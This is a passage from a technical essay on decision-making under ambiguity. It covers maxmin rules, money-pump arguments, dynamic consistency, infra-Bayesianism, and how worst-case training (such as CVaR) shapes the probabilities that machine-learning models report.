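The effect is more drastic in an example from Siniscalchi. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are black, at most 30 are red and the rest are yellow. The chooser learns that the ball isn't yellow and then bets on black or red. If a yellow ball would have paid nothing, the rule keeps every distribution, and the probability of red is anywhere from 0 to 0.5. If a yellow ball would have paid 1, betting on red is one of the two best plans at the start, and a chooser who adopts it keeps only the distribution that makes black and red equally likely. The chooser has the same information in both cases, but treats the odds as known only in the second, because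 of a prize that can no longer be won. Siniscalchi finds nothing inconsistent in this. But theorists since Ellsberg have taken ambiguity to be a matter of how much information a person has, and Siniscalchi thinks that having to give this up is a serious drawback of keeping to plans.

Infra-Bayesianism, a research program in AI alignment, keeps the maxmin rule and protects earlier plans in a different way. According to AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed it for agents whose environment may not match any hypothesis they can consider, and for agents whose environment can simulate what they will do. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* builds the theory on credal sets and the maxmin rule, and applies it to reinforcement learning.

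An infra-Bayesian agent attaches a number to each distribution in its set to record what the agent would have gained if the news had been different. In the coin game, suppose the agent has heard S. Each distribution keeps the probability of 0.5 that it gave to S, without rescaling it to 1. The attached number is 0.5(0.65 − u), the expected gain from buying after not-S. Buying now adds 0.5(u − 0.35), for a total of 0.15 whatever u is. Declining adds nothing, so the lowest total is −0.05, when u is 0.75. The agent therefore buys, without discarding any distributions.

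This agent violates Learning Elimination too. If the trader had been unwilling to sell after not-S, the attached number would be zero, buying would have a lowest total of 0.5(0.25 − 0.35) = −0.05, and the agent would decline. The news, the ticket and the price are the same in both cases, so the agent behaves differently only because of an offer it would have received if the referee had announced something else.

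Whether this is a defect depends on the purpose of considering the worst case. Someone who wants the best guarantee for a whole policy, judged once at the start, should act this way, because buying only after S is a worse policy than buying in both cases. That is a natural aim for an engineer who designs an agent and then leaves it to run. Someone who instead asks on each occasion what is best given what they now know will side with Elga and Gustafsson.

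### Keeping to the plan anyway

A resolute chooser doesn't change how they update. They value the heads ticket at 0.25 after the announcement but buy it for 0.35 because that was the plan. The philosophers Edward McClennen, David Gauthier and Lara Buchak have used resolute choice to block arguments of this kind. The strategy works against both of Elga and Gustafsson's pumps, since a resolute chooser who wanted the heads ticket at the start will still have it at the end, and won't need to pay to remove a later temptation.

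The obvious complaint is that the chooser now does something they think is a mistake. Richard Bradley and Stefánsson (not Seamus Bradley, who criticized Complementarity) take this complaint seriously in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, although they defend ambiguity aversion. They compare ambiguity with fairness. Suppose you can give a prize to one person outright, or toss a coin to decide which of two others gets a slightly smaller prize. You choose the coin because it gives both of them a chance. Once it has landed, giving the full prize to the first person would be more efficient. But that would take back the fair chance you gave the other two, so you still have a reason to do what you planned.

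Bradley and Stefánsson find no such lasting benefit in Ellsberg's case. A person who dislikes unknown odds picks the bet whose odds are known. If news then makes those odds unknown, they no longer have that reason to prefer the bet. Sticking to it would mean ignoring a change in their information that they saw coming, which is strange for someone who cares how much they know about the odds.

That seems a fair criticism of a person who is free to reconsider. It has less force against a program that carries out a fixed plan, because the program makes no later choice. The plan must still include a response to every offer that might come up.

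### Paying for commitment

Siniscalchi prefers to give up dynamic consistency. A theorist might want it along with consequentialism and the freedom to model any attitude to ambiguity, but no theory can have all three in full. Without dynamic consistency, the chooser may change their mind, but they anticipate this and plan around their later preferences, as the sophisticated chooser does.

Critics object that such a person will turn down free information. Siniscalchi answers that they turn it down only because accepting it would mean losing their commitment to a plan. Someone who could bind themselves to any plan would always accept the information, since they could bind themselves to ignore it.

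The paper separates the value of news from the loss caused by being unable to commit, using a ball drawn from an urn of 30 black balls and 60 that are red or yellow in an unknown ratio. You can bet on "black or yellow" or on red for a prize of 10, either now or after learning whether the ball is yellow. Without the news, your best bet is "black or yellow", whose lowest expected payoff is 3.33. If you had the news and could commit to a plan, you would bet on "black or yellow" if the ball is yellow and on red if it isn't. That plan wins with a known probability of 2/3 and is worth 6.67, so the news adds 3.33. But if you can't commit, then on learning that the ball isn't yellow you will prefer to bet on black, because there may be no red balls. You then win if the ball is black or yellow, which is worth 3.33 again. Being unable to commit cancels the full value of the news in this example, but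 only part of it in others.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that commitment makes sense against a craving for cigarettes, which has a physical cause, but not against one's own model of uncertainty, which one can revise. Siniscalchi replies that both the craving and ambiguity aversion come from processes in the brain. Siniscalchi also argues that people can drop a model if they dislike what it recommends, so we should assume that someone with ambiguity-averse preferences has already thought them over and still has them.

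Elga and Gustafsson have an answer that doesn't depend on cravings. Their sophisticated chooser pays a fee for a ticket that they could have kept for free by declining every offer. A defender can say that declining every offer wasn't a real option, because the chooser knew they would accept the later trade. But this defense is awkward for Siniscalchi, who dismisses naive choice as irrational because it can lead to strictly dominated choices. The sophisticated chooser also ends up worse off in every state than if they had refused everything. To treat naive and sophisticated choice differently, a defender has to count only the plans a person would actually carry out as available to them. That is reasonable for choices made by separate selves, but less convincing for one person who endorses both preferences and pays to stop one of them from taking effect.

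### Which principle people give up

In *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity* (2021), Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues tested what people do when they can't satisfy both principles. In March 2018, 157 participants in Rotterdam made bets worth €10 on cards drawn from bags. One bag held 200 numbered cards. Of the 100 odd-numbered cards, 33 were red and 67 were blue or yellow in an unknown ratio. The even-numbered cards had the same composition.

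Participants chose one color to bet on if the card was odd and one if it was even. Choosing red for both wins with 66 of the 200 cards. Choosing blue for odd and yellow for even wins with exactly 67, because the unknown numbers cancel out, so this hedge is slightly better than red. The experimenters then revealed whether the card was odd or even and let participants choose a color again. At that point only one of the two original choices still matters, so the hedge no longer works. An ambiguity-averse person who keeps to the plan stays with blue or yellow, while one who considers only the remaining possibilities switches to red.

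Based on a separate pair of bets, 51 participants were classified as ambiguity-averse and 66 as neutral. In the ambiguity-averse group, 47% violated dynamic consistency and 26% violated consequentialism. In the neutral group, both figures were 21%. Nineteen ambiguity-averse people satisfied both principles, which in theory they can't do if they also prefer better odds of the same prize. Eighteen of them had chosen red both times, passing up the slightly better hedge. Bleichrodt and colleagues suspect that many of these people took a shortcut, since red is easy to recognize as the bet with known odds and the mistake cost only 5 cents on average. Among the ambiguity-averse people who did choose the hedge, 77% switched to red after the news and 18% kept to their plan.

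So people who dislike ambiguity mostly behave as Siniscalchi's theory and the money pumps assume, and few behave as Hanany and Klibanoff's rule or resolute choice requires. This doesn't show that they are right to behave this way. The experiment also can't tell naive people from sophisticated ones, because participants chose their colors without knowing that they would get news and a second choice.

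### Choosers who don't foresee the tree

Dynamic consistency means carrying out one's plans, but Hill (2020) points out in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity* that people can only plan for news they expect. The usual arguments use a decision tree, on the assumption that the chooser has the same one in mind.

In Hill's example, an investor is considering a company whose new drug will turn out regular, good or bad. The investor is sure that "regular" has a probability of 1/3 but has no idea how likely the other two are, as in Ellsberg's three-color urn. The standard argument supposes that the company will report only whether the drug is bad. But the investor may think it will report everything, or nothing. Hill's version of dynamic consistency requires the investor to prefer an option now if they would prefer it after every report they think possible. An investor who would favor one option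 after "not bad" and the other after no report can therefore prefer either today without violating this condition. Hill proves that for any collection of beliefs the investor might come to have, some ambiguity-averse beliefs today are consistent with them, as long as the investor expects more than one possible report.

Elga and Gustafsson rule this out by assuming that the person knows exactly what choices they face. For that case, Hill also proves that a dynamically consistent chooser's credal set must be rectangular with respect to a partition if the chooser knows they will learn exactly which of its cells is true. This means that any probabilities the set allows for the cells can be combined with any of the distributions the chooser might have after learning which cell is true, chosen separately for each cell.

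The coin example doesn't have this property. The probability of heads is u after S and 1 − u after not-S, so a low value in one case always comes with a high value in the other. A rectangular set would include a distribution that gives heads a probability of 0.25 after both announcements, and therefore 0.25 beforehand. A chooser with this set values the heads ticket at 0.25 from the start, the same as the U ticket. They have no preference for the coin that could reverse, so neither pump works on them.

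The drawback is that a person now values a bet on the coin at 0.25, despite knowing the coin is fair, because a referee is going to speak. Hill accepts that a choice about information can change a person's present beliefs, and compares this to how buying insurance can change the probability of damage. But insurance may change that probability by making people careless, whereas the referee's plans have no effect on the coin.

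A trader can also exploit the change by keeping the referee secret. The chooser, expecting no news, values a U ticket plus 0.01 at 0.26 and a heads ticket with a debt of 0.01 at 0.49, so they swap the first for the second. The trader then mentions the referee. The chooser's credal set becomes rectangular, which lowers the value of the heads ticket and debt to 0.24, so they swap both for a U ticket worth 0.25. They have the U ticket again but have lost 0.01 for certain, before the referee has said anything. Hill thinks someone whose preferences change unexpectedly may be foolish without being irrational. Still, a person with a single probability would not have valued heads differently after hearing about the referee.

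Hill also disputes the claim that ambiguity-averse people refuse free information. Hill compares the credal set you would have after accepting an offer of news, but before hearing it, with the set you would have after refusing. Hill proves that a dynamically consistent chooser never does worse by accepting, whatever the later options, if and only if the first set lies inside the second. Suppose the investor already expects to learn whether the drug is regular, and someone offers to reveal whether it is bad. The investor can gladly accept if this comes on top of the other report, but may refuse if it replaces that report, because accepting would then mean giving up information they expected to get. This argument is persuasive for the investor, but it fits the coin less well, since there the chooser's set grows even though they weren't expecting any other news that the announcement could replace.

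Bradley and Stefánsson agree with Hill that choosing among bets when more information is coming is a different problem from choosing among the same bets without it. They reject Reduction, the assumption that a person must rank a plan in a decision tree as they would rank a single bet with the same payoffs. On their account, an ambiguity-averse person can have the preferences Ellsberg described when choosing once and still behave consistently in the tree, but they no longer have those preferences in the tree.

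### Trading only when no distribution says it will hurt

All the choosers so far compare the worst case for one holding with the worst case for another, and the two worst cases may come from different distributions. Under a more conservative rule, a chooser accepts a trade only if what they would get minus what they would give up has a lower expectation of at least zero.

In the pump for naive and myopic choosers, the trader's first offer is a heads ticket and a debt of 0.01 in exchange for a U ticket and 0.01 in cash. The expected value of the difference is

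(0.5 − 0.01) − (u + 0.01) = 0.48 − u

which is lowest when u is 0.75, at −0.27. The chooser refuses, and the pump never starts.

This protection is general. After any news, each trade the chooser accepts has an expected value of at least zero under every distribution in the updated set. Averaged over the possible announcements, the accepted trades together have an expected value of at least zero under every distribution in the original set, so they can't add up to a loss in every state. This holds even for a myopic chooser, provided they update prior by prior. A chooser who looks ahead also has no reason to pay to avoid later offers, because they know they will accept only trades that at least break even on average under every distribution.

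The rule does make people reluctant to trade what they have. Someone with a U ticket won't exchange it for a heads ticket plus 0.24, and someone with a heads ticket won't exchange it for a U ticket plus 0.24. Mohlin and Gärdenfors (2025), in *Ambiguity aversion and value uncertainty generate an endowment effect*, use this to explain why people ask more for a thing they own than they would pay to get it. Their agents judge each trade by its worst case relative to the status quo, so a seller considers the case where the thing is worth the most, and a buyer considers the case where it is worth the least.

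Critics can also say that such a person has incomplete preferences, since they rank neither ticket above the other. Gustafsson argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that incomplete preferences are open to money pumps of their own. In the simplest kind, a person holds a heads ticket and can't rank it against a U ticket, even if 0.01 is taken off the heads ticket. Their preferences allow them to swap heads for U, and then U for heads minus 0.01. If they make both swaps, they end up with the ticket they started with, minus 0.01.

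The conservative rule blocks this pump too, because the two swaps have lower expectations of −0.25 and −0.26. But it does so by adding to the person's preferences a bias toward whatever they already hold. Two people with the same beliefs, tastes and options will end up with different tickets because they started with different ones. The rule also loses the benefits of hedging. Its followers refuse both of Elga's bets even if they look ahead, because each bet looks bad by itself, so they miss a guaranteed $5. Of the six replies, this one protects best against loss, but it isn't really a defense of maxmin, which is supposed to value whole holdings.

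### Two games against a bookmaker

Grünwald and Halpern (2011), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, explain the change of mind by treating the worst case as a bookmaker who picks the distribution from the credal set that is worst for you. In one game the bookmaker picks before the news arrives, and in another the bookmaker picks after hearing it. The best strategy in the first game is the plan that maxmin recommends at the start, while the best strategy in the second is what maxmin recommends after updating prior by prior. When the set contains only one distribution, the two games are the same because the bookmaker has nothing to choose.

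Grünwald and Halpern give an example in which the best plan made before seeing an observation differs from the best choice after conditioning on it. You have to predict whether Y is 0 or 1, knowing that it is 1 with probability 2/3. You will first see X, which may be related to Y in any way. If the bookmaker has to pick the relationship in advance, you should ignore X and always predict 1, which is wrong a third of the time. If you condition on X, the probability that Y = 1 could be anything from 0 to 1, whichever value you see. Your safest prediction is then a coin toss, which is wrong half the time. They prove that this conflict disappears when the set of distributions is rectangular and every distribution in it gives each possible observation a positive probability.

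The maxmin chooser with the coin values heads at 0.5 before the announcement, as if the bookmaker had to settle on one value of u, and at 0.25 after it, as if the bookmaker could still choose. These are different games, so the chooser needs to decide which one they are in. If the bookmaker picks first, they should follow the original plan, as in Hanany and Klibanoff, infra-Bayesianism or resolute choice. If the bookmaker picks after the news, heads is worth only 0.25 from the beginning, as it is with Hill's rectangular set. Whether there is life on a distant planet is already settled, so the game in which the bookmaker picks first seems to describe the coin example better. In that case, the mistake that the pump exploits is prior-by-prior updating, not ambiguity aversion itself.

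Elga and Gustafsson can accept most of this. The disagreement is again about Learning Elimination, the premise that rules out playing the first game to the end.

### What exploitability proves

Elga and Gustafsson acknowledge that inferring irrationality from exploitability requires more support, including a proof that suitable preferences without ambiguity sensitivity are safe from money pumps.

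Running the pumps also takes a lot of knowledge and control. The trader needs a referee who knows whether U is true and will reveal only whether it matches the coin. If U is about life on a distant planet, there is no such referee. The trader also has to know what the chooser prefers before and after the announcement and whether they look ahead, and has to control the order of the offers. A sophisticated chooser pays only if they believe the later offer will come. Critics usually reply that the trader is just a device for exposing a fault that exists whether or not anyone exploits it. That is a good reply if the question is whether the preferences are consistent with each other, but less good if the question is how much money a person will lose.

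The philosopher Richard Pettigrew similarly points out that a rule that does badly in one sequence of choices may do better in others. Suppose traders sell tickets on propositions like U for 0.4. Someone who gives each proposition a probability of 0.5 will buy them, and if only 30% turn out true, will lose an average of 0.1 per ticket. The maxmin chooser won't pay more than 0.25, so loses nothing. If 60% turn out true, the buyer gains an average of 0.2 per ticket and the maxmin chooser gains nothing. To say which rule is better overall, we would have to know how often each situation comes up, and we can't learn that from a money pump.

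Infra-Bayesians argue that Bayesians can themselves be Dutch-booked. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* motivates the theory with a thought experiment called "Dutch-booking Bayesians". *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* attributes the problem to the agent's hypotheses, which all have low computational complexity. The agent is therefore certain that the world does too, and it runs into trouble when that is false.

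In one such case, a machine runs a copy of a Bayesian agent before each round to find the probability p that the agent will give to the next bit being 1. If p is at least 0.5, the machine sells the agent a ticket for p that pays 1 if the bit is 1, and then prints 0. Otherwise it buys the same ticket from the agent for p and prints 1. The agent loses at least 0.5 every round. It never learns to predict the machine, because a hypothesis that described the machine would have to include a simulation of the agent, and the agent has no hypotheses that complex. A maxmin agent that gave every bit a probability range from 0 to 1 would refuse all these trades.

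This isn't strictly a Dutch book, because the Bayesian would have won on some sequences of bits. The theorem by Catonini and Lanzani guarantees that the Bayesian never accepts bets that lose in every state, even with a wrong model. It still loses every round here because of how this particular machine works. The example shows that avoiding sure loss is only one of the things we want from a decision rule. It doesn't show how well the maxmin agent would do against a machine that wasn't hostile.

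The AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues in *Knightian uncertainty*, without using money pumps, that an agent following maxmin expected utility would do badly and gain nothing in return. The essay's main example has two boxes with two drawers each, and you have to pick a drawer without knowing which box you have.

| | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer A | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,300 (expectation $3) | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of winning $99,500 (expectation $5) |
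| Drawer B | Win $2 | Win $10 |

If the odds of the boxes are completely unknown, maxmin compares the drawers' worst-case expected values, $3 for A and $2 for B, and picks A, which loses $1,000 99% of the time. Most people would pick B. Soares concludes that maxmin doesn't make anyone cautious, since it protects against unknown odds but not against risks with known odds, and that people who want to avoid ruin should put that into their utilities. That is right, but a defender of maxmin can say the same, because maxmin would also pick B if the utilities reflected how much losing $1,000 hurts. The example counts against recommending maxmin as a form of general prudence, but not against Ellsberg's choosers, who only wanted to avoid unknown odds.

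Soares also describes a tennis match that has already finished, where you are sure that one player was bound to win but have no idea which. Your probability for each player could be anything from 0 to 1, so under maxmin you would refuse a bet at a billion to one on the player of your choice. Refusing would be absurd, but you can avoid it by tossing a fair coin to pick the player, which gives you a known probability of 0.5 of winning. However, someone else has to place the bet before you see how the coin lands. Once you know that it picked Anabel, one of the players, your probability of winning is unknown again and you will want to cancel the bet, which is the same change of mind that makes the money pumps work.

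Soares's last complaint is that maxmin choosers always act defensively, however favorable their circumstances, while expected-utility maximizers get rich. Whether maxmin choosers stay defensive depends on their credal set. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is either 25% or 75%, and the distributions in the chooser's set give the 75% hypothesis probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9. The probability of heads on the next toss then ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. Ten heads in a row multiply the odds in favor of the 75% hypothesis by 3^10, or 59,049, under every distribution in the set. The range shrinks to almost exactly 0.75, and the chooser will bet on heads about as readily as anyone else. The complaint is correct about a chooser who starts with every distribution over sequences of tosses, because that chooser learns nothing from the ten heads.

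## What probabilities a worst-case-trained model reports

Dutch books and money pumps exploit prices and choices, so whether they work on a trained model depends on the numbers it reports. Some models give a single probability distribution for each input, such as 0.4 for rain and 0.6 for no rain. Others give a separate worst-case figure for each event, and these figures need not add up to 1 because a different distribution may be the worst for each event. Others give intervals or a whole credal set. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2025) puts most kinds of classifier output into one format by treating a single distribution as a credal set with one member. This makes models easier to compare but hides how the numbers were produced.

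### One forecast per input

Suppose you know only that the probability of rain is between 0.1 and 0.3, and you must announce a single forecast q. Under the logarithmic score, your penalty is −ln q if it rains and −ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. The table gives the expected penalty at each end of the range.

| Forecast | If the true probability is 0.1 | If the true probability is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
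| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.63 |

Each of these forecasts has its highest average loss when the true probability is 0.3, and a forecast of 0.3 minimizes that worst-case loss. If the range is 0.3 to 0.7 instead, a forecast of 0.5 has the lowest worst-case loss. Its average loss is 0.69 whatever the true probability is, while a forecast of 0.4 would have an average loss of 0.79 if the true probability were 0.7.

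Both answers follow from a general result. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, define the generalized entropy of a distribution P as the lowest expected loss that anyone who knew P could achieve:

H(P) = min over forecasts q of E_P[loss(q)]

The generalized entropy of a distribution measures how hard the outcome is to predict. It is Shannon's entropy for the logarithmic score and p(1 − p) for the Brier score on a single event with probability p. Grünwald and Dawid prove that, under a strictly proper scoring rule and some technical conditions, the forecast with the lowest worst-case expected penalty over a closed, convex set of distributions is the distribution in the set with the greatest generalized entropy. This holds even when the forecaster may announce a distribution from outside the set.

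To see why, let P* be the distribution in the set with the greatest entropy, H(P*). Every forecast has an expected penalty of at least H(P*) under P*, so no forecast has a worst case below H(P*). Forecasting P* achieves this bound if its expected penalty is never higher under any other member of the set. Suppose the forecast stays at P* while the true distribution moves in a straight line from P* toward another member. Plotted along that path, the expected penalty is a straight line, and the entropy is a smooth curve that touches the line at P* and never rises above it. The penalty line can't slope upward, because the entropy curve would then also rise at first, and some member of the set would have more entropy than P*.

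With two outcomes and either of the usual scores, the worst-case forecast is the probability in the range closest to 0.5, not the one that makes rain most likely. A range of 0.7 to 0.9 therefore gives 0.7. With more outcomes, the forecast is the distribution in the set closest to uniform. For a range of 0.1 to 0.3, the worst-case forecast equals a maxmin chooser's selling price for a rain ticket. For 0.7 to 0.9 it equals the buying price, and for 0.3 to 0.7 it equals neither. The forecast doesn't show how wide the range was, since a report of 0.5 could come from a range of 0.3 to 0.7, from complete ignorance or from a fair coin.

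Grünwald and Dawid neither recommend nor criticize forecasting in this way, but they warn that maximizing entropy can conflict with Bayesian updating. Suppose tomorrow will be cloudy with probability 0.4, rainy with a probability between 0.1 and 0.4, and otherwise sunny. Entropy is greatest when rain and sun each have probability 0.3. If you then learn that it won't be sunny, conditioning this forecast gives rain probability 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. But updating each prior in the set gives rain a range of 0.2 to 0.5, and the worst-case forecast from that range is 0.5.

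A trained model makes forecasts for many inputs with one set of parameters. Farnia and Tse (2016), in *A Minimax Approach to Supervised Learning*, extend the entropy result to this case, using sets of distributions in which inputs have the same frequencies as in the data. With squared error and log loss, their approach yields well-known regression models, so an ordinary-looking model can be the best one for the worst case. *Generalized Maximum Entropy for Supervised Classification* (2020) shows that the classification rule with the lowest worst-case loss is also the best rule for the distribution of greatest entropy. If that is the true distribution, no rule has a lower expected loss.

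### When some outcomes cost more than others

A worst-case forecast does shift toward an outcome that carries its own penalty. Suppose we add 2 to the logarithmic penalty whenever it rains. The score is still strictly proper, because the forecast doesn't affect the extra penalty. But the worst-case distribution now makes rain likely, and if the probability of rain can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, the worst-case forecast rises from 0.5 to 0.7.

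Unequal losses can also have the opposite effect. Grünwald and Dawid point out that one can turn almost any decision into a proper scoring rule by scoring each forecast by the loss from the action that is best under it. For the umbrella decision, carrying the umbrella has an expected loss of 0.1(1 − p) and leaving it at home has an expected loss of 0.9p, where p is the probability of rain. The generalized entropy is the smaller of the two. It is greatest at p = 0.1, where the two actions are equally good. Within the range 0.3 to 0.7 it is greatest at 0.3, so the hedged forecast of rain is below 0.5. Hedging moves the forecast toward the probability with the greatest generalized entropy, which is 0.5 only if the losses are symmetric.

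### Training on the worst losses

A common form of worst-case training minimizes the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which is the average of the worst fraction τ of the losses. Wang and colleagues train the networks in their ensemble with this objective, but write δ instead of τ. In October 2026, Löhr and colleagues proved that CVaR isn't proper, meaning that the best forecast for an input under this objective can differ from the true probabilities, even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model.

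They start from a standard formula:

CVaR = min over v of { v + (1/τ) E[max(loss − v, 0)] }

The best threshold v is roughly the loss that only the worst fraction τ of cases exceed. For a given v, the best forecast for each input minimizes the expected amount by which the loss exceeds v. Losses below v don't affect this objective, so a forecast can have a somewhat larger loss on likely outcomes, up to v, in order to reduce the loss on unlikely ones.

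For the proof, suppose forecasting the true distribution puts the losses of some outcomes above the threshold and the others below it. If the forecast moves a small enough step toward the true distribution conditional on the loss being above the threshold, the same outcomes stay above it, so only their expected penalty matters. Under a strictly proper score, the step lowers this penalty, so the true distribution is not even a local minimum.

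In Löhr and colleagues' example, the two outcomes have true probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the loss is logarithmic and the threshold is 0.5. A forecast of 0.8 has a loss of 0.22 if the likely outcome occurs and 1.61 if the unlikely one does. Since losses up to 0.5 don't count, the best forecast for the likely outcome drops to about 0.61, which reduces the loss on the unlikely one to 0.93. The same forecast is best for every true probability above 0.61, so 0.7 and 0.99 would both be reported as 0.61. By symmetry, everything below 0.39 is reported as 0.39, and only probabilities between these limits are reported unchanged. With the Brier score (p − y)² and a threshold of 0.25, the best forecast for any uncertain event is 0.5, because it keeps both possible losses from exceeding the threshold.

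This fits the entropy result. If the example has only this one input, a threshold of 0.5 corresponds to averaging about the worst 51% of losses. Weights of up to 1/0.51 can raise the probability of the unlikely outcome from 0.2 to about 0.39, which is as close to uniform as they can make the distribution. The forecast of 0.61 for the likely outcome is therefore correct under the reweighted distribution, but that outcome's original probability is 0.8.

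Löhr and colleagues' method trains the network in the ordinary way and applies the threshold only afterward, when it chooses a forecast for each credal set. They corrupted images of tissue to various degrees and used them to compare this method with two that train on CVaR. Their method had an equal or lower CVaR at every tail level and degree of corruption. Its average loss was slightly higher on mildly corrupted images and lower on badly corrupted ones. However, as the credal set grows to contain every distribution, the forecasts approach uniform, which still does well on CVaR but has a much higher average loss.

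They also simulated a clinic where patients are healthy or have flu or sepsis. Sending a septic patient home incurs a loss of 20, and putting a healthy patient in intensive care incurs a loss of 8. Decisions based on an ordinary network's forecasts had an average loss of 1.63 per patient, and 10.2 over the worst tenth of patients. Their method raised the overall average to 1.97 but lowered the average over the worst tenth to 6.7. Applying the threshold rule to the ordinary network's single forecast also reduced the worst losses, but its average loss was roughly three times as high because it sent nearly everyone to intensive care.

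One group of septic patients in the simulation had unusual symptoms and was rare in the training data. When Löhr and colleagues left this group out entirely, a CVaR-trained network did as badly as the ordinary one, while their own method's tail cost stayed at 6.9. CVaR training can give more weight only to rare examples that are in the data.

### An ordinary forecast for another population

Worst-case training can produce the same model as ordinary training on different data. In *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, Słowik and Bottou (2021) consider training that minimizes the highest loss across several distributions, such as data from different groups of patients. They prove that under weak conditions, at any local minimum of this worst-case loss, the average loss on some mixture of the distributions has zero slope. If the loss is convex in the model's parameters, that point is also a global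 minimum of the average loss, so ordinary training on suitably reweighted data could have found the same model.

Suppose two clinics send in scans that look alike, and the disease is present in 10% of these cases at clinic A and 60% at clinic B. Worst-case training over the two clinics with the logarithmic score gives a forecast of 0.5. This is the correct probability if 20% of the patients come from clinic A and 80% from clinic B, and a Bayesian with a single probability distribution who assumed that mix would report it too. If half the patients actually come from each clinic, 35% of them have the disease, so the forecast isn't calibrated.

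The set can cover more than one kind of uncertainty. In *Structured Credal Learning*, Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2026) pair every plausible population of inputs with every plausible labeler, such as each hospital with each doctor, and allow any mixture of these pairs. The expected loss under a mixture is an average of the expected losses under the pairs, so no mixture can be worse than the worst pair. With three hospitals and four doctors, training needs to consider only 12 distributions, and the trained model still gives one forecast per input.

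Neural network losses are not convex, so the stationary point may be a local maximum of the loss on the mixture. Słowik and Bottou construct an example with a single parameter but think this is unlikely in large networks. They also show that the usual efficient algorithms for worst-case training can't find such maxima. They see no substantial practical difference between running these algorithms and ordinary training on a well-chosen mixture.

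The mixture depends on which groups have high losses, whatever the reason. If one clinic has bad cameras, its cases stay hard to predict however good the model is. Worst-case training may then make predictions slightly better for that clinic and much worse for everyone else. Słowik and Bottou suggest subtracting a constant from each group's loss, such as the lowest loss that a model trained on that group alone could achieve. Subtracting that lowest loss changes the forecast in the two-clinic example from 0.5 to about 0.33, because a disease rate of 60% is harder to predict than one of 10% and worst-case training no longer counts that difficulty. They also prove that a local minimum of the average loss on any mixture of the groups is a local minimum of worst-case training for some choice of constants. The same groups can therefore lead to quite different forecasts, depending on which constants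 the engineer subtracts.

### Worst-case figures for each event

A system can instead report each event's worst-case probability. One way to get these probabilities is to start with a distribution P, such as an ordinary model's forecast, and choose a number τ between 0 and 1. The credal set then contains every distribution that gives no outcome more than 1/τ times its probability under P. CVaR training puts the same limit on each example's weight.

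If an event has probability p under P, its probability is highest when all its outcomes are at the limit, unless that would take the total above 1. So

upper probability = min(1, p/τ)

The lower probability is 1 minus the upper probability that the event doesn't happen:

lower probability = 1 − min(1, (1 − p)/τ)

With τ = 0.8, a forecast for three kinds of weather gives these figures:

| Weather | Forecast | Lower probability | Upper probability |
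|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Cloud | 0.3 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Sun | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.625 |

The upper probabilities add up to 1.25 and the lower ones to 0.5. No single distribution gives all three kinds of weather their upper probabilities, so the column can't be used as a forecast. Dividing the upper probabilities by their total would make them add up to 1, but it would also remove all the caution and return the original forecast.

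These figures are coherent in Walley's sense by the envelope theorem, which *Coherent Risk Measures and Upper Previsions* (Pelessoni and Vicig, 2001) states for upper previsions. Each upper probability is the highest expected value of a ticket on an event over the credal set, which is not empty because it contains P. For a gamble with many possible payoffs, the highest expected value is the average of the largest fraction τ of them. If the payoffs are losses, this average is the CVaR, which Löhr and colleagues accordingly describe as a coherent upper prevision.

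Pelessoni and Vicig show that value-at-risk, another cautious-looking figure and a common measure in finance, doesn't always avoid sure loss. Value-at-risk is the threshold where the worst fraction τ of losses begins, whereas the CVaR is the average of those losses. Suppose there are three equally likely outcomes and three contracts, each of which costs its holder 1 in a different outcome. Each contract loses money with probability 1/3, so with τ = 0.4 its value-at-risk is 0. Someone who priced contracts this way would accept all three for almost nothing and then lose about 1 whatever happened. The CVaR of each contract is (1/3)/0.4, or about 0.83, so someone who charged that much for each would more than cover the loss.

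A network can also learn its lower and upper probabilities separately. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier method, the credal deep ensemble, that trains the lower probabilities with a worst-case loss and the upper ones with the ordinary loss. Neither set has to add up to 1, and training with two losses doesn't by itself make the probabilities coherent.

### Intervals and credal sets

The class intervals from Wang and colleagues' own ensemble are coherent because each end of an interval comes from one network's forecast, and the credal set of all distributions that fit the intervals includes every network's forecast.

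The set may contain more than the networks' forecasts and mixtures of them. Suppose one network gives three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The first class is twice as probable as the second in both forecasts and in every mixture of them. But the intervals also allow probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which don't have that ratio. Like the football fan's intervals in Walley's example, these intervals leave out a judgment common to all the forecasts.

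The set may also omit distributions that the training guarded against. Suppose the likely outcome for a single input has probability 0.9, and each network reports the best forecast for its own objective under the logarithmic score. The network with δ = 1, trained in the ordinary way, reports 0.9. The network with δ = 0.5 trains against weights that can double the probability of the unlikely outcome, so it reports 0.8. The ensemble's interval is therefore 0.8 to 0.9, while reweightings with the same limit allow 0.8 to 1. The upper part is missing because worst-case training moves forecasts toward 0.5, and no objective favors reporting the highest probability that the weights allow. In practice the networks also start from different random parameters, which can widen the interval in either direction.

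Wang and colleagues found that their ensemble consistently did better than earlier credal methods and a standard ensemble at detecting unfamiliar images and at deciding which medical images to leave unclassified. Löhr and colleagues later tested how well the spread of each credal set distinguished familiar photos from unfamiliar images. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the ensemble scored 0.918 when the unfamiliar images came from a similar collection of photos and 0.972 when they were pictures of house numbers. An ensemble whose networks differed only in their random starting points scored 0.918 and 0.971, so worst-case training seems to have added very little in that test.

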